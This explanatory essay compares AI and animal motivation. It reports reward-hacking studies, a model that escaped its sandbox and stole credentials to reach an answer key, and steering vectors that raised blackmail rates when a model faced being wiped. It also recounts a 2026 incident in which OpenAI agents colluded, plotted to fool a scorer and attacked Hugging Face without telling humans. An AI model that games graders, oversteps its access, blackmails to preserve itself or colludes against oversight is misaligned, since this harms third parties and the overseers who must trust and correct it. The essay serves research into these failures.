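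| Model | How it learned of the tricks | Disrupted the monitor | Framed a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |

Almost all of the misbehaviour behind the 65% figure was in one test. A comparison model that went through the same training with the tricks disabled also came to misbehave slightly more. Two of the four models became more misaligned from training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this with their models. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating was easy to produce but spread inconsistently to other behaviour.

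One explanation for the spread is that a model learns from what the cheating means as well as from the act itself. If a model is told not to use a trick but is rewarded for using it, training may strengthen disobedience along with the trick. Developers can try to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the trick is allowed. The model is still rewarded for the trick, but it is no longer disobeying instructions when it uses it.

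MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this helped, but the open-model evidence is less encouraging. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions, ranging from a request to hack to a request not to. It learned to cheat under all six, soonest when told to hack and latest when told not to. The instructions had some effect on wider misbehaviour, but the worst results in the monitoring and framing tests came with inoculation prompts. The researchers later suspected that one of their training settings had reduced misbehaviour, so the experiment is not a strong test of the idea. If reframing does work, developers would need to know how a model interprets what it did in an episode, as well as the reward it received, to predict what it will learn.

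### A model that pursued the score

In a larger experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as the company's Opus models on 80 production exercises that they knew it could exploit. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model it was trained from never carried out unauthorised attacks. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons.

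However, the model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and offered no high score for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode. Its training seems to have produced a fairly specific tendency to pursue a high score when one was available, with little concern for harm.

A model can pursue a reward it never receives as an input. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray technical data showing that a grader would reward even numbers. The model answered 4. It had never experienced that reward, but it had enough information to work out which answer would earn it.

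They also checked whether training a model to cheat makes it more responsive to graders in general. As in their promise-breaking test, they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, this time about which programming style it preferred. They also taught each copy that another authority, such as the developer, preferred the other style. The gap between how often the two copies used a given style measures how far the model sides with the grader. In a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, the gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, so learning to cheat doesn't always make a model more responsive to graders.

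Reward could favour dispositions other than pursuing a score in one episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that an AI might instead seek reinforcement for each action, or want to be deployed whether or not it gets a reward. The three dispositions could be hard to tell apart during training.

Hacker-Opus resembles an animal responding to a cue, because signs of a grader trigger the behaviour. A rat that has eaten its fill also loses interest in food, but Qi and colleagues don't report whether a high score on one task makes the model pursue the next score less. Researchers could test this by giving the model two tasks in the same conversation and telling it after the first that its score was perfect.

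### Estimates of success inside a model

Even without a critic, a model might develop its own estimates of how well it is doing. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates in models solving reasoning problems. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well with fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons as with all of them. Xu and colleagues call this small set value neurons.

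They also report "dopamine neurons", whose activity reflects changes in the chance of success. To measure that chance, they stopped a solution after each paragraph and had the model finish it several times. If 30% of attempts starting before a paragraph succeeded and 80% of those starting after it did, the error for that paragraph would be 0.5, ignoring discounting. In their examples, one neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step, and another's dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

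To test whether value neurons matter, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. In one of these layers, silencing value neurons also impaired performance on two other reasoning tests but made little difference to the recall of facts.

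Xu and colleagues describe this causal evidence as preliminary. The neurons they chose may have unusually strong activity, so silencing them could disrupt reasoning regardless of what they represent. Removing third-layer neurons chosen by a standard method for finding important neurons, which doesn't use reward, also reduced accuracy, to 48.2%.

Even a true estimate of success would not show that the model wants to succeed, just as a student can know that an exam is going badly without caring. The comparison with dopamine is even looser, because a burst of dopamine can strengthen connections in the brain, while the model's weights were fixed when Xu and colleagues recorded these signals. The signals could still affect the rest of an answer. Researchers could test this by raising the activity of the model's dopamine neurons when a solution is going badly and checking whether the model persists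 with that solution.

### Desperation and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that strongly affected its choices. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They could add the resulting emotion vector to the model's activity or subtract it, much as Mini and colleagues did with cheese in the maze.

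In one test, the assistant learns from emails that it may soon be wiped, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72% of trials when the researchers added a small amount of the "desperate" vector, and in none when they added the same amount of the "calm" vector. In programming tasks with no honest solution, it cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the desperate vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. Its text could look composed while it cheated. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative.

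The desperate vector also became more active without any intervention as the model's attempts at one programming task failed, and its activity fell once a cheat had passed the tests. This is somewhat like a drive, which grows while an animal goes without something and weakens when the animal gets it. However, Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting neural activity that held the assistant's emotional state. The vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words being processed, including other characters' emotions, though the model can look back at earlier text to work out how the assistant should feel. If someone deleted the failed attempts from the conversation, the model would continue as though they had never happened, whereas a rat that forgot it had missed a meal would still be hungry.

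In another of their experiments, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, enough that an activity previously chosen half the time over an alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time. But the vector may have made the activity seem more pleasant without making the model want pleasant things more. The maze experiment was ambiguous in the same way, because removing the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

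*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a sceptical reply, accepts that the vectors affect what Claude writes, but argues that an emotion in an animal does more, reorganising attention, the speed of decisions and motivation together. It also notes that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent patterns found in Claude. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such computations in language models can tell us about those in brains.

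Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything, and a developer has reason to worry about a 72% blackmail rate whether or not it involves an emotion. The objection matters more for prediction. An observer who knows that an animal is afraid can expect several changes at once. The desperate vector increased both blackmail and cheating, so it connects some behaviours, but fear produces a much more coordinated change.

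### A pain signal without a search for relief

Pain would be a clearer case of motivation, since animals usually work to end it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models from five families. They compared the models' activity on sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain with their activity on sentences about fear, anger, harmless sensations and neutral events. The difference gave a pain direction in every model. The direction was about as clear in models that had only been pretrained, which suggests that the models learned it from human text. Activity along this direction was also stronger when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when users described their own suffering.

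Nautilus, reporting on an earlier version of the study, described a model that pressed a button for pain relief even when doing so harmed the user. This would have looked very much like a drive, but the researchers rejected that interpretation in the third version of the paper after further experiments.

One experiment used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned to stop it from automatically denying that it had feelings. With the pain direction added, the model chose to delete a user's photos instead of turning on a lamp 83% of the time, compared with 10% with a sadness direction and never with no added direction. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, it deleted the photos 75% of the time if the button offered no relief, but only 55% if the button promised some. When relief was free, the model took it 56% of the time with the pain direction and 86% without it.

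The researchers also asked the model which of two buttons was better to press and, separately, which was worse. With the pain direction added, the model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It seemed drawn to the harmful option regardless of the question, which is hard to interpret as a preference. Without the added direction, the model chose the harmful button in none of 560 trials that followed conversations in which users insulted or manipulated it. Halving the strength of the added direction also removed most of the effect.

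Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may make the model play a character in pain. They also suggest that the model's behaviour could resemble passive coping, in which animals exposed to inescapable pain stop trying to get away. The model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so it was not too confused to respond. But failure to seek relief is weak evidence of pain on its own, because a system without pain would not seek relief either.

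Asking a model what internal states it has doesn't settle the question. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added the same direction to three models and asked them what had changed. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a probe could distinguish added pain from added sadness in its activity. After a little training, two smaller models reported the added direction perfectly, so the information was available to them. Ferrara also found that, in the networks' later layers, the direction does not respond specifically to harm aimed at the model. A model may therefore have an internal state that it doesn't report, and that state may not work like the human one researchers name it after.

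### Does retraining remove a disposition?

When a reward stops, an animal's learned response to the cue usually fades, which psychologists call extinction. But the response can come back. Ivan Pavlov found that a dog's extinguished salivation returned after a rest. In 1979, Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported that rats learned to fear a tone in one chamber, lost the fear in a different chamber, and showed it again when they returned to the first. The usual explanation is that extinction leaves much of the old learning in place and adds new learning that suppresses it, at least for a while and in a particular setting. A single stored value for the tone, like the one in the earlier worked example, would not rise again by itself after it had fallen.

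Withholding reward works differently in GRPO. If developers stopped rewarding any answers, all the advantages would be zero and the habit would remain. Some versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would gradually pull the habit back towards its original strength. Without that penalty, developers have to reward an alternative or penalise the habit when it occurs.

Training also has fewer opportunities to correct a habit as the habit becomes rare. If a model cheats in one answer out of 100, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no cheating, so they provide no direct evidence against it. A small tendency to cheat can therefore survive a long period of good behaviour and become common again if a later exercise rewards it.

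Golechha and colleagues saw cheating disappear and return in several long training runs. The models learned to cheat, then their reward collapsed almost to zero, and with more training they learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. The researchers don't know why. They weren't trying to train the cheating away, so this isn't a true counterpart to extinction, but it shows that a period without cheating doesn't guarantee that training has removed it.

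There is better evidence that a change of context can bring out a behaviour. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training left this behaviour largely intact. The models resembled Bouton and Bolles's rats, which were calm in one chamber and afraid in the other. However, the researchers deliberately trained the models to depend on context, whereas the rats learned to do so during extinction.

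A model that has learned to please graders might develop such a dependence without anyone intending it. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what graders reward, not its underlying preferences. Golechha and colleagues found tentative evidence of a similar problem in one Olmo model that had learned to hack. Telling the model in the prompt that it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act well. The samples were small, so the finding needs repeating.

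Pavlov's result has no direct equivalent in a released model, because fixed weights don't change during a rest. Given the same input and the same random choices, the model will behave next month as it does today. But its context can change a great deal when users give it new tools, longer tasks or a prompt that resembles an old training exercise. To check whether retraining has removed a habit, developers should test the model in the situation where it first learned it, as Bouton and Bolles did with their rats, and in situations where nothing indicates that its behavior will be graded.

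## The 2026 Hugging Face attack and agents that knew the rule

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during a test, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of those 700 wrote as they worked that the attack was out of bounds.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. On 26 August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and OpenAI released its own technical report the same day.

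### A test that some agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. But some of the flaws don't lead to the flag, so those tasks can't be solved within the rules. OpenAI says that there are 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that none of its models has ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board.

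Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the programs. They did not submit them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such scorer, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

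This search led to the attack because agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, counting every motive an agent expressed. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%.

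OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. This overlaps a good deal with the account from Wijk and colleagues, but a solution is of little use to an agent that already believes its task is impossible, which favours their account. Their figures are rough, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, assigned the labels, and they had little time to check them.

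OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small percentage attacked anyone. But of the 533 that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined.

### Doubts, pressure and silence

In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described what they were doing as unintended, and that none took the attack to be part of its task. One agent noted that it was going beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings suggest that Fortune (2026) was wrong when it reported in late July that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

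Doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another went on using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a real person, and the third apparently dropped the idea.

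The neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes one agent's objection in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026). Before running code on Hugging Face's servers, the agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent urged it to keep going, and it went back to work.

The strongest pressure that Wijk and colleagues describe was on an agent to run an experiment on the test, even though doing so was likely to make it fail its own task. The agent had promised to run the experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result could help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, though the researchers could not confirm that it did.

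They found no agent that told a human about the problem. They searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report it, but didn't look for one.

### Knowing a rule and caring about it

Zador argues that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. He counts a system as knowing that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and as caring if the fact changes what it does.

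This avoids the question of whether the agents feel anything, and researchers could test it. Suppose they tell 100 agents that Hugging Face has given permission, and 95 join the attack. They tell another 100 that it has not, and 90 join. The lack of permission changed about five decisions in 100, so the agents care about permission, but not much. The incident doesn't allow this comparison, because none of the agents had permission.

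Hundreds of agents redirected days of work because they believed, wrongly, that a scorer would read their transcripts. Many also knew that Hugging Face was off limits, but this kept very few of them away. By Zador's definition, the agents cared a great deal about the scorer and very little about the rule.

Mr. M also knew something important without acting on it when he was drowning, but he wasn't doing anything else either. The agents were extremely active, so they may have had a concern about Hugging Face that was outweighed by something stronger, much as another behaviour could override the search for food in the foraging robot. If a concern is outweighed every time researchers test it, then by Zador's definition the agent doesn't care. The abandoned email suggests that some agents did have a concern that could change what they did, perhaps when acting on it meant giving up little. The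 difference between an outweighed concern and an absent one matters for prediction, because an outweighed concern could start to affect behaviour once the competing motive weakens.

Zador contrasts the agents with brains, in which he says a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. The Transmitter describes the helpful, harmless behaviour that post-training rewards as a veneer that can easily be stripped away. An animal's hunger is harder to remove by persuasion, and it can direct everything the animal knows about where food is and how to get it.

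The salt-deprived rats are a good example of this kind of control. But strokes and drugs changed what the patients wanted, so a drive that is hard to change through argument can still be easy to damage.

### Rewarded habits or group behaviour?

Another explanation is that the agents did what training had rewarded. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. When OpenAI reviewed the training, it found that cheating and probing outside the permitted limits had become more common as training went on, and that some of this behaviour had earned reward. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

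A reader made a similar suggestion in a comment on an essay that one of the investigators wrote for the blog Planned Obsolescence. The reader suggested that the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating or hiding information might have helped it do so.

The agents that risked their own tasks don't fit this explanation well, because an agent that only wanted to pass would not do that. Some of them thought they had already ruined their chances, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the main model to collaborate, so helping others could itself be a rewarded habit. But if training can explain both selfish and generous behaviour, the explanation is harder to refute, so it needs evidence about which training exercises produced which behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training. The Decoder reported that METR had separately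 called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

The agents may also have been responding to their situation and to one another. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board who took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, after one of them confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. New arrivals often joined whatever work was under way without much thought about whether it would help them pass.

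OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that context matters. In a new version of the test, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. If the model was the same in both setups, as the comparison implies, training alone can't explain the difference. But these results are preliminary and don't isolate the influence of other agents.

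Agents also broke rules before they were in contact with other agents. In early May, several days before the first message on an earlier board, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. The agent that started the main board in July was already looking for a way to cheat when it noticed the others. The group probably made the attack much larger, but it doesn't seem to have made the agents willing to break rules.

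### What a repeat could show

These explanations could all be partly right, but they predict different results if researchers repeated the test with impossible tasks. The table gives a simple version of each.

| Change to the test | Agents lack a durable concern about harm | Training rewarded persistence and cheating | Agents followed context and peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, but no contact between agents | They still break rules when it helps | They still break rules, especially on long attempts | Far fewer break rules |
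| Peers present, but training never rewarded cheating | They object at first, then give way under pressure | Few join | Most still join |
| Same model and peers, with a firm instruction to stay in bounds | They comply until another agent urges them on | Old habits return when honest methods fail | The result depends on whether the instruction or the group has more influence |

If agents with different training refused to join even under pressure, that would count against the view that they need something like hunger to make them follow rules. Zador could reply that the new training had created a lasting want. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the agents still refused during long tasks, in unfamiliar settings and after repeated urging from other agents.

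Something similar happened on 19 July, when agents running a different internal OpenAI model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. This suggests that the problem was not confined to one model. But it doesn't show which explanation is right, because the second group benefited from the first group's work and the two models may have shared some training.

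OpenAI has since shut down the main model and restricted access to it, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the original test. They could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, giving it a transcript that ends when an agent objects, followed by a message from another agent. The message would urge the agent to continue in some runs, support the objection in others, and be about something unrelated in the rest. If the agent were much more likely to continue after being urged to than after an unrelated message, that would be direct evidence that peers can overcome its objections.

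### Hunger also breaks rules

Hunger is a strange model for good behaviour, since it often drives animals and people to break rules they know. A dog may steal food from a table after years of training not to. In 1944 and 1945, 36 conscientious objectors volunteered for an experiment run by the physiologist Ancel Keys at the University of Minnesota. They agreed to live for months on about half their usual food to help doctors treat starving people after the war. Some still ate in secret, and Keys eventually made the men go out in pairs to prevent it.

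Those men did care about the diet by Zador's definition, because most of them kept to it most of the time. But it left them hungry day after day, and sometimes they were hungry enough to break it.

An agent with an impossible task is in a similar position, because nothing it is allowed to do will let it pass. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. We would expect this if an unmet want kept pushing them towards new methods, but agents that work for longer also have more time to come across the board.

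The agents may therefore already have had a durable want, which was to pass the test. They worked towards it for days, and when one method failed they tried another. Making that want more durable would probably have made the attack worse. A lasting aversion to damaging other people's systems could have kept them out of Hugging Face, but only if it was strong enough to outweigh that want when the task was impossible and hundreds of other agents were carrying on.

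Choosing the right motivations for an agent is also hard because ones that sound good can lead to bad behavior. On the message board, agents volunteered for experiments in cheating because they were willing to help others at some cost to themselves, which is a trait most people would like an agent to have.

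## A proposal to build AI with a separate system that supplies its drives

Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a lasting aversion to damaging other people's systems. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute has spent years studying how the brain produces similar aversions. He thinks people's drives come from a part of the brain that is largely separate from the part that learns. If he is right, the programmers of a brain-like AI would themselves have to write the part that supplies its drives.

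### The part that learns and the part that steers

*Two subsystems*, which Byrnes last revised in January 2026, divides the brain by how each part gets its contents. It assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and striatum. Byrnes claims that these areas learn from scratch, meaning that genes specify their general wiring and learning rules, but the areas' output is useless to the animal early in life and improves only with experience. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It runs rules specified by genes, such as raising goosebumps in the cold or, when the body is short of food, starting to reward the cortex for finding some.

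Most of the basal ganglia therefore belongs to the part that learns. The striatum may help a hungry walker choose noodles, but on this account the hypothalamus is what makes lunch matter. Byrnes explains differences between species the same way. A squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining other people's respect.

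Each subsystem also does its own sensory processing. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird. Genes can connect a simple detector for such shapes in the midbrain to the circuit for running, since they specify both. They can't wire the visual cortex to that circuit in the same way, because each mouse's cortex learns its own way of representing birds.

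People also react strongly to things no gene could anticipate. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. In Byrnes's theory, much of that shame starts in the Steering Subsystem, which has no representation of scientists. Something has to connect concepts that the cortex has learned to reactions that evolution supplied, which Byrnes calls a symbol grounding problem.

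### From a thought to an action

Byrnes's answer is a set of predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. He suggests that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction, such as crying or cringing, from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. For the walker at the street corner, the process would go like this:

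1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll turn left for noodles".
2. The Thought Assessors forecast the reactions that usually follow such thoughts. One might predict a salty taste, and another predicts how good the thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these forecasts with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and returns a final valence. It can adopt the forecast or override it, as Byrnes thinks it does when a salt-deprived rat sees the salt lever.
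4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and begins to control the muscles. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another, such as "What about the café?"
5. Signals from the Steering Subsystem then correct the assessors, so a disappointing bowl of noodles changes the next forecast.

This differs from the central switch that Redgrave and colleagues describe, in which several plans compete at once. Byrnes accepts that such competition happens while a thought is forming, but he thinks people also compare one complete thought with the next. The thought of going to the café and the thought of going to the noodle bar would use many of the same cortical neurons in different patterns, so nobody could fully think both at the same time. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus represented places ahead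 on one path and then on the other. That fits Byrnes's account, but it doesn't show what makes a rat keep one plan and drop the other.

### From tickling to jokes

One of Byrnes's most detailed examples is laughter. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he argues that it evolved as a signal of play, which helps stop a practice fight from turning into a real one. He proposes a simple innate rule that triggers laughter when there is some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety.

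A father might tickle his baby in the kitchen, for example. The touches are slightly alarming, but his voice and smell are reassuring, so she laughs. As she laughs, her cortex is representing his wiggling fingers and the kitchen. A much simplified Thought Assessor could give each of these a strength, starting at zero, and predict laughter by adding up the strengths of whatever is present. It then changes each of those strengths by half the prediction error.

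| What happens | Laughter | Prediction | Strength of fingers afterwards | Strength of kitchen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickling in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen, no tickling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Tickling in the kitchen | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Kitchen, no tickling | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

After ten rounds of each, the strengths are 0.96 for the fingers and 0.02 for the kitchen. Byrnes proposes that a confident forecast can trigger the reaction by itself, so the baby now laughs when her father wiggles his fingers from across the room, even though the innate rule contains nothing about fingers.

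Other assessors, which forecast danger and safety, would extend the rule much further. If a friend in a pub jokes about you both losing your jobs, the words might produce a weak forecast of danger, while the friend and the pub might produce a stronger forecast of safety.

A reader commented on *A Theory of Laughter* that making up a joke isn't like this. The reader first notices a second interpretation of something someone said, then looks for the most interesting tension between the two interpretations, without keeping track of danger. Byrnes's later wording, in *A Theory of Laughter*, refers to high and low stakes, with danger and safety only as examples. This broader rule covers more jokes, but it is also harder to find a joke that would count against it. Byrnes expects researchers to find a specific group of neurons for laughter in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and Marblestone writes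 that experiments on tickled rats have already found the circuits. To support the rule, researchers would also need to show that such neurons respond to the combination of alarm and reassurance.

### What the programmers would have to write

A brain-like AI would learn its own concepts, but someone would have to write its reward function, the rule that determines its rewards. Byrnes thinks a few drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence, at least early in training. Many other common human drives apparently aren't, including hunger, fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness. As evidence that the social instincts aren't necessary, he points to some high-functioning sociopaths who seem to lack many of them and still understand the world well.

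Programmers could also choose drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or invent a better solar cell. Byrnes expects them to do this by default, since such drives are closer to what a company wants from its AI. But an AI rewarded only for the bank balance would care about people only as far as they affected the balance. A businessman who wants money usually also has instincts that make hurting people unpleasant, but programmers would not have written those instincts into this AI.

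Byrnes says nobody knows how to program the obvious alternative, a drive to do whatever the AI's supervisor wants. "What my supervisor wants" is a concept the AI has to learn, like "scientist", so the programmers would face the symbol grounding problem themselves.

AI developers could try to copy the human solution. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes sketches how compassion might work. Watching someone get punched in the stomach activates some of the same patterns in the cortex as being punched, so the assessor for cringing responds weakly. If innate detectors for faces and voices have just detected another person, the Steering Subsystem can treat that weak response as information about the other person's feelings. Another rule then makes it rewarding when people we like feel good.

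Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes it rewarding when people we hate feel bad. He traces the desire for admiration to it too, because a friend who has just made eye contact and looks pleased is probably thinking about us. A designer who copied the circuit to make an AI kind could also make it spiteful and vain. To get only the kindness, the designer would have to understand how liking and hating change the circuit's output.

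In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is very confident about innate detectors and the predictors that extend them, but he describes his specific examples of social instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the signal for "thinking of another person" might be. He suggests looking for it by finding an innate face detector and testing each of the places it connects to.

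### Rewards that read thoughts

Punishing an AI for stealing may not be enough, because a program can apply the punishment only when it detects a theft. In practice, it punishes the AI for getting caught. Suppose a theft is worth 10 to the AI and the penalty for getting caught is 30. If reviewers catch half of all thefts, the average payoff is 10 − 15 = −5, and training discourages stealing. If the AI gets better at hiding and reviewers catch only a tenth, the average payoff is 10 − 3 = 7, and training encourages stealing.

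In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. He believes that nearly all rewards in AI research are behaviorist, and that sufficiently capable agents trained on them will learn to behave well only when someone might catch them misbehaving. The email agent that Baum and colleagues imagined behaves this way, leaking messages only when no one reviews its traffic.

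Byrnes argues that human rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. He imagines a supernatural being offering him a series of buttons that would harm distant aliens without anyone ever finding out. The first would put a speck of dust in one alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, so he would press it. A later one would destroy a planet of billions to get his spouse a bubble tea. He would refuse because thinking about the aliens is itself unpleasant to him. If the AI in the example above lost 12 whenever it thought about harming the owner, stealing would bring 7 − 12, or −5, even though it would probably escape detection.

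Pride may work in a similar way. Byrnes suggests that people get a small reward whenever they imagine a friend's approval, so keeping a promise can feel good immediately, whether or not anyone hears about it. This gives people desires about how they act as well as about results. The difference matters for control of AI because an agent that only wants humans to end up in control could take over now and hand power back later, which it could not do if it wanted them to remain in control.

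An agent whose rewards depend on its thoughts can learn to avoid the penalised thoughts instead of changing its behaviour. Byrnes notes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that someone who feels another person's distress may help that person or shut them out. An AI might similarly learn to represent a theft in a way that its detector doesn't recognise. Its reward would improve just as much as if it had stopped stealing, so the programmers would need a separate way to check whether it had stopped.

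### Too much correction or too little

Byrnes also worries about how long rewards should keep correcting what an agent wants. Suppose someone sees a large spider, which brings a penalty of 1, and then closes their eyes. Being near the spider with eyes closed is similar to seeing it, so the learned value of that situation might be −0.6. If the penalty stops when the spider is out of sight and the learning rate is 0.5, that value moves to −0.3 after one update and −0.15 after two. The person would soon learn to relax around a spider they couldn't see.

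This doesn't happen if the assessor's forecast feeds into the reward, because the penalty of 0.6 then continues when the eyes are shut. But the assessor must not learn from seeing no spider, or its forecast would fade too. Byrnes thinks the brain prevents this by letting such assessors learn only at certain times. The assessors involved in compassion learn when other people are present and keep working when no one else is there, which would help explain why most people don't learn to cheat their absent friends.

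When correction stops, an early mistake can become permanent, as happens in geese. Goslings become attached to something they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, nearly always their mother. In Byrnes's sketch, an assessor learns what that thing looks like during those hours and then never changes. This is useful if the gosling saw a goose, but a gosling that saw a boot will follow the boot, even after later experience of geese.

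An AI whose desires stop changing early could be stuck with a similar accident. But if correction continues long enough, its desires will fit the reward function too closely, including any errors. For example, an AI rewarded for positive feedback might discover that it can get more by threatening people's families. Byrnes thinks stopping all correction at a set time is too crude. He would prefer to pause it selectively, but says he has no good solution.

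Readers of *Reward Function Design* suggested other approaches. One reader recommended research on rewards that would let people shut an AI down. That approach needs the AI to pursue its reward closely, so it conflicts with deliberately limiting correction. Another reader proposed that an agent could treat its reward as fallible evidence about what is valuable. Such an agent should hesitate before doing anything irreversible, since later evidence might show it was wrong.

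### The evidence from animals

Marblestone suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, and he thinks Byrnes's theory has good support, although the details are far from confirmed. He cites a 2023 paper in Nature by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The theory predicts this because a general learning system can be built by repeating one plan many times, while a large collection of innate rules needs many specialised parts. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, and they might need many cell types for those functions alone.

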